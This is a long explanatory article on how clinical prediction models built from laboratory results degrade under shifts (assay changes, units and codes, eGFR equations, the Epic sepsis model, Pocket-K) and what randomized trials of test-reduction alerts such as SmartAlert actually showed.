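*A global log for medical AI* describes a case at Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organization. Clalit used a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients would be hospitalized within a year. One input was the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit, and a few months later its monitoring software detected that the values had changed. The change grew over the next 18 months, as more patients had their LDH measured with the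 new kit.

Clalit then ran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, using the uncorrected values would have changed the risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points in nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 point in about 1%. Most of these errors seem too small to affect anyone's care, although the paper describes errors of this kind as clinically meaningful. LDH had little weight in the model, which had 47 other inputs. A model that predicted LDH itself would have been wrong by the full difference between the kits.

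Laboratories have their own ways of detecting a faulty analyzer. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a program by Zhou and colleagues that looks for a sudden bias in patients' results. They set the size of bias worth detecting according to how much each analyte varies within and between people, which gave 1.3% for albumin, 2.5% for glucose and 12% for the liver enzyme ALT. When they added such biases to old data, the program detected them after an average of 8 to 22 patient samples, while older methods needed 50 to more than 1,000. Such software is meant to find faults, not planned changes of assay, which the people responsible for a prediction model may never hear about.

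#### When the number of tests matters more than the assay

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined how changes in testing affected a model that predicts death in the hospital within two weeks. The model used 91 inputs, many of them laboratory tests, from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive assay for troponin in 2015. The researchers' statistical test detected no resulting shift in the data.

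They did find shifts at another hospital when the number of tests for BNP (a hormone that a strained heart releases) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) changed. The model's AUROC dropped by 0.12 in patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it dropped by 0.26 in patients with diseases of the nervous system, although some of these patient groups were probably small.

A change in how often doctors ordered a test harmed this model's performance more than a new assay did. This may not apply to models that predict a laboratory value. A new troponin assay might hardly affect a forecast of death, since the model has dozens of other inputs, but it would change the correct output for a model that predicts troponin.

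### Units and test codes

Laboratories in different countries report the same analyte in different units. A creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL is 88 µmol/L. If a model treated 88 as mg/dL, the value would be impossible for a patient, and software could easily reject it. A unit mistake is more dangerous with hemoglobin, which some European laboratories report in mmol/L. A hemoglobin of 8.0 mmol/L equals 12.9 g/dL, which is normal for a woman, but 8.0 g/dL is serious anemia. Because 8.0 is plausible in either unit, a check for impossible values would not detect the mistake.

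Inconsistently recorded units can also look like a change in patients. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) searched insurance records for outcomes that a model from the previous year predicted less well than a new one. The researchers later noted that one laboratory outcome on their list had not been cleaned, so its reference range varied with the spelling of the unit. Some of the apparent shift in that outcome may therefore have come from how the units were recorded.

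To combine results from several hospitals, developers usually rely on LOINC, an international system of codes for laboratory tests. Each code specifies details such as the analyte, the specimen type and the measurement method. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* explains that this information is rarely all in one place. A record may say only "glucose", so whoever assigns the code has to work out whether the sample was blood or urine from the unit, panel name or device.

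Hospitals often choose different codes for the same test. *Encoding laboratory testing data* compared the codes five US medical centers used with those the manufacturers recommended. Of 331 tests, 136 (41%) had a different code, and the rate varied considerably between centers. Many of these mismatches may be harmless, since several codes can describe nearly the same test. Others could cause a model to split one test into two or combine two different tests.

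Automated coding of laboratory tests helps but also makes serious errors. *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* tested a system based on a language model with Chinese and American laboratory data. The system chose the right code for about 90% of tests in both. The researchers counted confusing blood with urine, or one analyte with another, as a major error. Even with the best language models, major error rates reached up to 9% on the American data and up to 12% on the Chinese data.

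### Damaged specimens

The number of falsely high potassium results from burst red cells depends on how staff draw and transport the blood, and on whether the laboratory reports or withholds results from damaged samples. These practices can differ between hospitals.

An AI-ECG model can look less accurate than it is when damaged specimens produce falsely high potassium results. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have hyperkalemia and another 10 have a falsely high result. A model that flags 90% of the real cases and 20% of everyone else would flag 18 of the 20 real cases and 2 of the 10 false ones. Measured against the laboratory's results, its sensitivity would be 67% (20 of 30), although its true sensitivity is 90%. If the hospital improved its blood drawing and eliminated the false results, the measured sensitivity would rise to 90% without any change to the model.

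A model that uses other results from the same tube can have the opposite problem. Red cells contain a lot of LDH and the enzyme AST as well as potassium, so a damaged sample tends to have high values for all three. A model could learn to use high LDH and AST to predict the falsely high potassium results from these samples. Its predictions would become too high if the laboratory started withholding potassium results from damaged samples but kept reporting LDH and AST.

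### New drugs and changing treatment

Drugs can change the relationship between two analytes. Trimethoprim, an antibiotic, raises creatinine by blocking one of the routes by which the kidneys remove it, even if they are filtering as well as before. SGLT2 inhibitors, originally diabetes drugs, are now also used for heart failure and kidney disease. They tend to raise hemoglobin, and creatinine often rises slightly in the first weeks of treatment. A model trained before SGLT2 inhibitors became common could wrongly predict worsening kidney disease from that rise in creatinine.

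Prescribing habits also change without new drugs. *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning* found that during the study, doctors prescribed hydrochlorothiazide with lisinopril less often, and amlodipine with lisinopril and metoprolol more often. Average creatinine and C-reactive protein also rose. Both kinds of change made the study's models, which predicted blood-pressure control, less accurate. A similar change in prescribing could also affect potassium predictions. Lisinopril tends to raise potassium and hydrochlorothiazide tends to lower it, so patients who switch from the first combination to the second stop taking the drug that kept their potassium lower. A model with data only on lisinopril use would then underestimate their potassium.

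The relationship between laboratory results and disease can differ even between wards. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared patients with and without sepsis in nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables differed significantly between the groups, but in intensive care only 38% did. White-cell count, creatinine and C-reactive protein did not differ significantly in some services, while lactate did in all nine. Part of this variation between services may come from their patient numbers, since differences are harder to detect in small groups. An abnormal creatinine may also be weaker evidence of sepsis in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill.

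### When experts redefine the result

The correct value of a test result can change when people decide to calculate it differently. For example, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) shows roughly how much blood the kidneys filter, in mL per minute for a standard body size. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, age and sex. An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease.

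Many US laboratories used an equation from 2009 that also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In 2021, a task force of US kidney specialists recommended a new equation without race. They objected to treating a social category as a biological one, and the higher estimates could delay specialist care or a transplant for Black patients. For men with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the equations are:

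2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 60-year-old man, they give these values:

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009, Black | 2009, not Black | 2021, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 69 | 59 | 63 |
| 1.4 | 63 | 54 | 58 |

The new equation moves a Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 from an eGFR above 60 to one below it, and a man who isn't Black with a creatinine of 1.3 from below 60 to above it. A model trained on older records to predict an eGFR below 60 would be wrong for both men, even though their blood and kidneys haven't changed. If race was one of its inputs, the model would also have learned the old equation's race multiplier and would keep applying it.

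Laboratories did not all switch to the new eGFR equation at once, so records from around 2021 can contain a mix of old and new values. This shift is unusually easy to correct, because a developer can recalculate every old eGFR from the stored creatinine, age and sex, and then retrain the model. An even safer approach is to predict creatinine and let the laboratory apply the current equation. After a change of assay, however, a developer can recalculate old results only if the laboratory ran some of the same samples on both systems.

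A laboratory can also change its reference intervals. If it lowers its upper limit for potassium from 5.1 to 5.0 mmol/L, the target changes for a model that predicts "abnormal" but not for one that predicts the value. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, lists new reference intervals, analyzers and methods among the local changes that can make an earlier evaluation less valid.

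### Pocket-K at a later time and in another city

Pocket-K is an AI-ECG model that detects hyperkalemia from a single lead, the one that most handheld recorders and watches use. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled single-lead ECG for non-invasive hyperkalemia detection*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) further trained ECGFounder, the same network that ECG-LabWAS used, on tracings from a Beijing hospital, each paired with a potassium result from within an hour. They tested the model on other patients from the same period, patients who came to the hospital after July 2021, and patients at a hospital in Tianjin.

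| | Same period, Beijing | Later patients, Beijing | Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | about 1,040 | 5,054 | 18,976 |
| AUROC, potassium above 5.5 mmol/L | 0.936 | 0.858 | 0.808 |
| AUROC, potassium of 6.0 or more | not given | 0.940 | 0.861 |
| Patients with chronic kidney disease | about 4% | 4.7% | 11.2% |
| Main makers of ECG machines | GE, Philips | GE, Philips | Nalong, Nihon Kohden |

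The AUROC fell more between the two Beijing groups (0.078) than between the later Beijing patients and Tianjin (0.050), even though the Beijing hospital used the same machines for both groups. A test on patients from the same hospital and period was therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform even at that hospital a few years later. The way the researchers chose the later group may have contributed to the larger drop. To keep the groups separate, they excluded everyone in the earlier data, which would remove many long-term patients. Some of those patients may have had tracings that were easy to classify.

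In Tianjin, the machines, patients and hospital all changed, so the study can't show which change lowered the AUROC. ECG-LabWAS also did worse at detecting high potassium in its second hospital.

#### False alarms, prevalence and calibration

Tang and colleagues' model must have given more false alarms among the later Beijing patients than in the first test, although they suggest that it was robust to changes over time. They report that it detected 85% of cases among the later patients, compared with 83% in the first test, but its AUROC fell to 0.858. For any model with an ordinary ROC curve, the average of sensitivity and specificity cannot be higher than the AUROC, so specificity was at most about 87%, down from 96.6% in the first test. The share of patients with normal potassium who got a false alarm therefore rose from about 3% to at least 13%.

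The paper does not give the rate of hyperkalemia in any of the three groups. The confidence intervals for the first test are consistent with a rate of about 5%, at which a little over half of the alarms would be correct. Tang and colleagues say that hyperkalemia was less common in Tianjin and the positive predictive value was lower. The lower rate of hyperkalemia is surprising because more of the Tianjin patients had kidney disease. One possible explanation is that a few very sick patients may have supplied many of the high results in Beijing, where the hospital contributed about 2.5 tracings per patient to the development data, compared with 1.3 in Tianjin.

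Tang and colleagues don't report calibration results either, leaving them to future studies. If the rate of hyperkalemia did fall in Tianjin, the predicted probabilities there were probably too high, as in the two-hospital example.

The researchers put more weight on the negative predictive value in Tianjin, which was above 99.3% for potassium above 5.5 and 99.91% for potassium of 6.0 or more. They take the second figure to mean "a very low probability of missed clinically urgent events." But the model missed 18% of the recordings from patients with potassium of 6.0 or more. The confidence interval is consistent with 17 missed out of 92. If those 92 were among the 25,223 recordings from Tianjin, predicting potassium below 6.0 for every recording would have been right 99.6% of the time.

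Tang and colleagues also found that chronic kidney disease was more common among Tianjin patients with a false alarm (3.2%) than among those the model correctly cleared (1.2%), as was heart failure (4.4% and 1.3%). The model may therefore be responding partly to heart and kidney disease instead of potassium. The kidney disease figures are hard to reconcile with the 11.2% reported for Tianjin as a whole, so cases may have been counted differently.

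These tracings all came from standard hospital machines, and the researchers used one lead from each. They left out damaged blood samples. They built a handheld version and showed that it works on example recordings, but did not test its accuracy. Using a watch at home would change the equipment and patients again.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involved a related tool, a sepsis prediction model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which makes the record software used by many US hospitals. The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes from laboratory results, vital signs and other data. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from Epic's documentation.

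In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 6.6% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Part of the gap came from defining sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by reflecting doctors' existing suspicion of an infection.

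Later tests found large differences between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list nine hospitals from one study. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in two where fewer than 5% did. A higher sepsis rate alone would not lower the AUROC, so the patients must have differed in other ways. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several diseases. Across all 11 hospital results in the review, the pooled AUROC was 0.65.

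#### COVID-19 and the new version

COVID-19 then changed hospitals' mix of patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had canceled planned operations, but the total number of alerts still rose by 43%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker.

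Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems. All four had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study does not show how well it would work without adjustment.

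The scores still did not mean the same thing at every hospital. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

The model's reliance on the complete blood count (CBC) also affected some hospitals more than others. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no CBC result yet. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a CBC, because they had no usable score. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the reported accuracy covers only 70% of Michigan's cases. A hospital with a slower laboratory would have more patients without a usable score.

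According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### Unequal errors between groups of patients

A shift can also affect some patients more than others within one hospital. A well-documented example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates the blood's oxygen saturation by shining light through a finger. Darker skin absorbs more of the light. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which looks acceptable, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

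Suppose a model uses the oximeter reading to predict whether arterial oxygen is dangerously low, and 10% of the measurements in its training data come from Black patients and the rest from White patients. For readings of 92% to 96%, the model will learn the average risk:

0.9 × 3.6% + 0.1 × 11.7% = 4.4%

That is slightly too high for White patients and less than half the true risk for Black patients. Overall calibration would look perfect as long as the mix of patients stayed the same. In a hospital where half the patients are Black, the average risk would be 7.7%, and the model would be badly calibrated. Subasri and colleagues mention that measurements from oximeters, thermometers and blood-pressure monitors can bias clinical models. Removing race from the inputs would not help here, because the error is already in the reading.

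Some deployed models perform measurably better for some groups of patients than for others. *A global log for medical AI* reports that BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those 65 or older. The gap between women and men, tracked over successive 18-day periods, briefly reached 0.31, but the researchers attribute that peak to small numbers of patients.

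A model's AUROC can be lower in older patients because they are harder for any model to rank by risk, so a lower value does not necessarily mean that the model is biased against them. Among younger patients, a few very sick people may stand out from many healthy ones, while most older patients have some abnormal results. Calibration within each group is often more informative, because it shows whether about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome in every group.

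When Wong and colleagues tested the new Epic model, they found no major differences in its performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would explain. This is reassuring but incomplete, because they counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, those patients would be counted as not having it, and a model that also missed them would appear accurate.

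Training on more varied patients can reduce some of these gaps. In Toronto, models trained at academic hospitals also worked in community hospitals. Models trained at community hospitals did worse in academic ones, with an AUROC 0.05 lower for patients aged 65 or older. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the average AUROC by 0.04 for both types of hospital. However, correcting for an oximeter that reads too high requires blood tests from enough patients in each group to measure the error, rather than more data of the same kind.

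## Using predictions to skip or speed up tests, and what the trials found

A hospital can use a predicted result to skip a blood test, sparing the patient a blood draw at the risk of missing a problem. It can also act on a prediction before the laboratory has finished the test, which saves time but could mean treating a problem that isn't there.

### When a test is worth skipping

Every blood test has a burden, which includes the needle, the lost blood, the staff's time, the cost and the chance of a misleading result. Skipping the test does harm only if the result would have been important, meaning that it would have changed the patient's care. Let p be the chance of an important result, H the harm of missing it and B the burden of the test. Skipping is the better choice when

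p × H < B, which is the same as p < B / H

Suppose missing an important result is 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary test. Then B/H is 1/50, so the doctor should skip the test only if the chance of an important result is below 2%. If a missed result could be fatal, as with high potassium in a dialysis patient, H might be thousands of times B, and hardly any prediction would justify skipping the test.

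An abnormal result is not always important. A patient whose creatinine has been high for years may need no new treatment when it is high again. H also depends on when the next test is due. If the patient will be tested again tomorrow, skipping today's test causes only a day's delay.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this kind of threshold in 1980. To apply it to a whole group of patients, researchers calculate a model's net benefit. With n patients and a threshold t = B/H,

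net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here a true positive is a tested patient with an important result, and a false positive is a tested patient with an unimportant one. At a threshold of 2%, t / (1 − t) is 1/49, so 49 unnecessary tests cancel out the benefit of finding one important result.

Suppose 1,000 patients are due for a repeat test and 50 of them would have an important result. The table compares testing everyone to using either of two models to skip 400 tests.

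| Policy | Tests done | Important results found | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 30.6 |
| Model A | 600 | 47 | 35.7 |
| Model B | 600 | 40 | 28.6 |

Using model B to decide which tests to skip is worse than testing everyone, even though 97.5% of the skips are correct. Of 400 skipped tests, 10 (2.5%) would have shown important results, which is above the 2% threshold.

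The formula also applies to acting early. In that case, a false positive is a patient who gets a treatment they don't need, and the threshold depends on how much harm the unneeded treatment does.

Some developers build this trade-off into the model. Princeton University's *Machine learning could reduce testing, improve treatment for intensive care patients* describes an algorithm that scores each possible test. The score rises if the patient's condition has probably changed since the last measurement and if the result is likely to lead to a treatment, such as antibiotics. It falls with the test's cost and its risk to the patient, and clinicians can adjust the weight of each factor. Most of the models below are instead designed to reach a certain accuracy, which doesn't show whether they skip the right tests.

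### Which tests a model would skip

*Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* (Xu, Hom and colleagues, 2019) used records from 191,506 inpatients at Stanford, the University of Michigan and the University of California, San Francisco. Its models predicted whether a result would be normal, using only information available before the doctor ordered the test. For tests that produce a single result, the best models at Stanford had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the last-value baseline.

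The researchers set each model's threshold so that 95% of its "normal" predictions should be right. On new patients, only one of the 12 most common single-result tests reached that target. The table lists five of the others, with the shares of skipped tests and missed results calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test | Results that were abnormal | Tests the model would skip | "Normal" predictions that were right | Abnormal results missed |
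|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 57% | 16% | 93% | 2% |
| Troponin | 33% | 57% | 93% | 12% |
| Magnesium | 26% | 39% | 91% | 14% |
| Potassium | 12% | 87% | 92% | 57% |
| Blood culture | 8% | 92% | 93% | 84% |

The models' "normal" predictions were about equally reliable for all five tests, but following them would have very different effects. Doctors who followed the sodium model would skip few tests and miss almost no abnormal results. Doctors who followed the blood culture model would skip nearly every culture, including 84% of the ones that found bacteria. That model's negative predictive value of 93% is hardly better than the 92% from assuming that every culture is negative.

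Using a 95% target for every test amounts to assuming that a missed abnormal result is about 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test. That may be reasonable for a slightly low magnesium, but not for a bloodstream infection. Xu and colleagues agree that the right threshold depends on the test and the patient, and say they used a single target for clarity. They also point out that many orders are for panels. A doctor may still need a panel if just one of its results is uncertain.

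#### Leaving out a fifth of intensive-care tests

In *Predict or draw blood*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to choose which intensive-care tests to omit and to estimate the missing results. It could omit 15% of tests while losing less than 5% in accuracy. According to Ronzio and colleagues, accuracy for normal and abnormal results was still above 90% when the model omitted 33% of tests.

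Skipping a test makes later predictions harder because the model has one less result to work from. If it skips Monday's hemoglobin and predicts it wrongly, the mistake can also affect Tuesday's prediction. To address this, Yu, Li and colleagues trained a model later that year to treat the tests as a series of linked decisions (*A deep learning solution to recommend laboratory reduction strategies in ICU*, 2020). It covered 12 common lab tests, including potassium, creatinine and hemoglobin. In 7,755 patients whose records had not been used for training, the model omitted 20% of the tests and correctly predicted whether the result was normal or abnormal for 98% of the omitted tests.

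That accuracy applies only to the one-fifth of tests that the model omitted, which were presumably the easiest to predict. The paper's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy imply that about 55% of the omitted results were abnormal, so the model often skipped a test because it predicted the same abnormal result again. This can be sensible for a patient with a long-standing kidney problem, but "abnormal" covers a wide range. Potassium levels of 5.3 and 7.0 mmol/L are both abnormal, so the model could correctly predict an abnormal result and still miss a dangerous rise.

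The model did better on results that changed from normal to abnormal or back. It recommended measuring 98% of them, while omitting a random fifth of tests would have left only 80% to be measured.

Larger reductions have come with more mistakes. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* (Devis, Catry and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2012 algorithm for patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. It would have halved the number of tests, but its false-negative rate was 11.5%, so it would have skipped some tests that could have changed treatment.

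None of these studies can measure the harm of skipping a test, because the patients in the records had the tests. If a result showed a problem, doctors could treat it. The studies count the results a model would have missed, but they don't show what would have happened to the patients without those results.

### Repeat tests in children

A September 2026 study from Israel looked at a simpler decision, whether an emergency department should repeat blood tests that a child has just had at a community clinic. In *Shall we repeat?*, Shuchami, Lazebnik and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7,813 visits in which the hospital repeated such tests within 12 hours. They counted a repeat as justified if a result had gone from normal to abnormal. By that standard, 13% of repeat CBCs were justified, as were 16% of repeat sodium and potassium tests and 19% of repeat C-reactive protein tests.

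They then trained boosted trees to predict which repeats would be justified. The accuracy was 92% for CBCs and 79% for C-reactive protein. Always predicting that a repeat was unjustified would have been right 87% and 81% of the time, so the C-reactive protein model was less accurate than this fixed answer. Shuchami and colleagues recognize that accuracy is a poor measure here, since the fixed answer would miss every justified repeat.

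In their more useful analysis, the researchers set the threshold low enough that the model missed no justified repeats. It would still have avoided 61% of the repeat CBCs, 51% of the sodium and potassium tests and 36% of the C-reactive protein tests. These are large reductions, but the researchers chose the threshold to produce zero misses in their own data, so a hospital using it on new patients would probably miss some justified repeats.

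The definition of a justified repeat also leaves out some important changes. If a child's C-reactive protein rose from 40 to 150 mg/L, it was abnormal both times, so the repeat would not count as justified. The researchers also tried a definition based on a change of at least 20%, which would include this repeat. But if a teenager's potassium rose from 5.8 to 6.8 mmol/L, an increase of 17%, the repeat would not meet either definition, although a doctor would urgently want to know about the rise.

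### SmartAlert

SmartAlert has been tested on patients in a randomized trial. Every six hours, Stanford's software sent data from the patient's record to a model that estimated the chance that the next complete blood count (CBC) would be stable. The developers had interviewed 20 clinicians to decide how much a result could change and still count as stable. If a doctor ordered CBCs daily or more often for a patient whose next result was predicted to be stable, an alert could appear and suggest stopping the repeat tests. The software randomly assigned patients to have the alert either displayed or recorded silently.

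Liang and colleagues ran the pilot from August 2024 to March 2025 in eight acute-care units at two hospitals, with 9,270 admissions. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54 CBCs when the doctor could see the alert and 1.82 when the doctor could not. This 15% reduction was statistically significant (p < 0.01) and amounts to about one fewer CBC for every four patients with an alert. The researchers found no adverse effect on their secondary safety outcomes.

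The reduction had looked larger in the first few months. By early November 2024, 47% of patients whose alert was displayed had another CBC within 28 hours, compared with 66% of those whose alert was silent, a relative reduction of 29%. The pilot's longer follow-up may explain part of the difference between the early and later reductions. If a doctor postpones tomorrow morning's CBC by a day, the patient avoids a test within 28 hours but may still have one within 52.

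#### How much the predictions added

Early figures cover the 311,012 predictions the model had made by November 5, of which 74% were "stable". Of the stable predictions that were followed by another CBC within 28 hours, 87% were right. Most results were stable anyway, so the 87% is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems.

The model's sensitivity for stable results was 77% and its specificity was 44%. Let s be the share of checked results that were stable. The stable predictions then consist of 0.77 × s correct ones and 0.56 × (1 − s) wrong ones. For 87% of them to be right, s must be about 0.83. Out of 1,000 checked predictions, the numbers would be roughly these:

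| | Result was stable | Result was not stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stable | 639 | 95 | 734 |
| Not predicted stable | 191 | 75 | 266 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The model's "stable" predictions were right 87% of the time, only four percentage points better than predicting "stable" for every patient (83%). The model also predicted "stable" for 95 of the 170 results that had meaningfully changed.

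A CBC result can fall outside the agreed range without changing anyone's treatment, so p in the decision rule is probably much lower than 13%. The figures also come only from patients who had another CBC. Doctors may have been more willing to stop testing patients who looked well, so stable results may have been more common among the patients who weren't retested.

The alerts may have been more accurate than the predictions as a whole. An alert required both a repeating order and a stable prediction, and by November only 1,211 alerts had fired, including the silent ones. Doctors could also dismiss an alert when they knew something the model did not take into account. Their reasons included an upcoming procedure and drugs that affect blood counts.

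#### Whether the pilot could have detected rare harm

The most worrying result of skipping a CBC would be a delay in finding internal bleeding or a serious drop in white cells or platelets. Such a delay should be rare, and the pilot was too small to provide much evidence about it.

The pilot was too small to detect rare but serious harm from skipped tests. Suppose that the 9,270 admissions were divided equally and, generously, that all 4,635 in the alert group had a displayed alert. At 0.28 fewer tests per admission, doctors would have skipped about 1,300 CBCs. If one skipped CBC in 1,000 led to serious harm, the pilot would be expected to include about one such case, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Even if none of the 1,300 skipped tests had caused harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 430.

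Doctors probably skipped far fewer tests. In the first months, only 635 of 9,537 screened patients (7%) had an alert, whether displayed or silent. If the share in the pilot was similar, about 300 admissions in each group had an alert, and doctors skipped fewer than 100 CBCs. Alerts may have been more common in the pilot's units, but almost certainly not every patient had one.

Comparing complications between the groups would have the same difficulty. Suppose a serious complication normally affects 1 in 1,000 admissions and the alert doubled that rate. With 4,635 admissions in each group, about five patients would have the complication without the alert and nine with it. The trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would need about 47,000 admissions in total.

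Doctors in the pilot ordered fewer CBCs when they saw the alert, and the pilot would probably have revealed a large increase in a common complication. It cannot show that skipping these tests is safe by the decision rule's standard, because it could have missed a rare harm serious enough to outweigh the benefit of fewer blood draws.

### Alerts without machine learning

The pilot compared SmartAlert with no alert, so it also can't show whether the model was needed. Some wasteful tests are easy to identify without a model. Xu and colleagues found that 6.7% of inpatient HbA1c tests at Stanford were repeats within 24 hours, even though HbA1c cannot change meaningfully in a day.

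NYU Langone in New York used a fixed rule to identify unnecessary CBCs. *A Campus-Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS*, by Saxena, Yang and colleagues, describes an alert that appeared when a patient's last two CBCs, both within 72 hours, looked stable. The white-cell and platelet counts had to be normal, and the hemoglobin had to be at least 8 g/dL, with a change of no more than 1 g/dL.

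Over two and a half years, this alert appeared 193,000 times in four hospitals, and doctors did not order the CBC in nearly 37,000 of those cases. Saxena and colleagues call this a 20% reduction in CBC orders, although the figures suggest that 20% is the share of alerts that doctors followed. They estimate savings of $375,000 to $1.1 million, or about $10 to $30 per avoided test. The study had no randomized comparison group, and they had not yet studied whether patients' care was as good as before.

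Massachusetts General Hospital's laboratory was short of staff who could do manual differentials, in which a technologist examines a blood sample under a microscope to count the types of white cell. A complicated differential can take more than half an hour. In July 2022, the hospital introduced alerts for inpatient orders that repeated a complete blood count (CBC) with a differential daily, more than once a day or "as needed". The alerts suggested a CBC without a differential or less frequent differentials. They did not appear for cancer patients, active transplant patients or research participants.

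Carpenter (2025) reports that the number of complete blood counts (CBCs) with a differential fell by 32%, and the number of manual differentials by 22%, after doctors began receiving alerts about daily or more frequent orders. Doctors followed 33% of the alerts about daily orders and 55% of those about more frequent ones. But the number of plain CBCs rose, since many doctors switched to them. A plain CBC still needs a blood sample, so the alerts probably saved much more laboratory work than blood. Six other hospitals in the same system then introduced the alerts, and their orders for CBCs with a differential fell by 9% to 54%.

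The effect at Massachusetts General seems to have come partly from doctors changing their habits. The alert about daily orders appeared 1,001 times in the first full month but later averaged 612 times a month, presumably because doctors were placing fewer of these orders.

Not every alert has a lasting effect. Devis and colleagues list a study of an alert about procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, in a 25-bed intensive-care unit. The hospital switched the alert on and off every four weeks. Testing was 18% below its pre-study rate in the first period with the alert, but only 0.4% below it in the second.

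Hospitals can also reduce testing without alerts. One intensive-care unit in the review cut tests by 24% by removing some from its standard panels. Two others used teaching, feedback and limits on certain tests, and ordered 59% fewer tests than before in the first year. The reduction shrank to 48% in a second year without supervision and to 30% after the program ended. Devis's team estimates a typical reduction of about 30% across the studies it reviewed. Most of these studies compared a unit with its own past, so other changes could have contributed.

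SmartAlert's 15% can't be compared directly with these figures because it comes from a randomized trial in different patients and measures something different. A better comparison would randomly assign patients to SmartAlert or a rule like NYU Langone's. The model might do better with patients whose results are abnormal but steady, since the NYU rule requires normal white cell and platelet counts. Any benefit would also have to justify the extra work of running and monitoring the model, which a fixed rule mostly avoids.

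### A randomized trial of potassium alerts in Taiwan

The Taiwanese researchers behind the AI-ECG potassium model tested whether its predictions could speed up treatment. Their trial, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026, ran in the emergency department of a teaching hospital in Taipei. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence Identified Dyskalemia Using Electrocardiogram (AIDE)* lists 14,989 patients, all adults who had an ECG. The trial excluded anyone treated for abnormal potassium before the ECG.

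According to the trial's registry record, reproduced in Syfrah (2021), a red message appeared on the doctor's screen if the model predicted a high risk of abnormal potassium in a patient in the alert group, even if the doctor was working on another patient's record. Patients in the other group received usual care. To avoid too many false alarms, the participating doctors had agreed beforehand that at least 40% of alerts should be correct. The main outcomes were the shares of patients who received treatment for high or low potassium within three hours.

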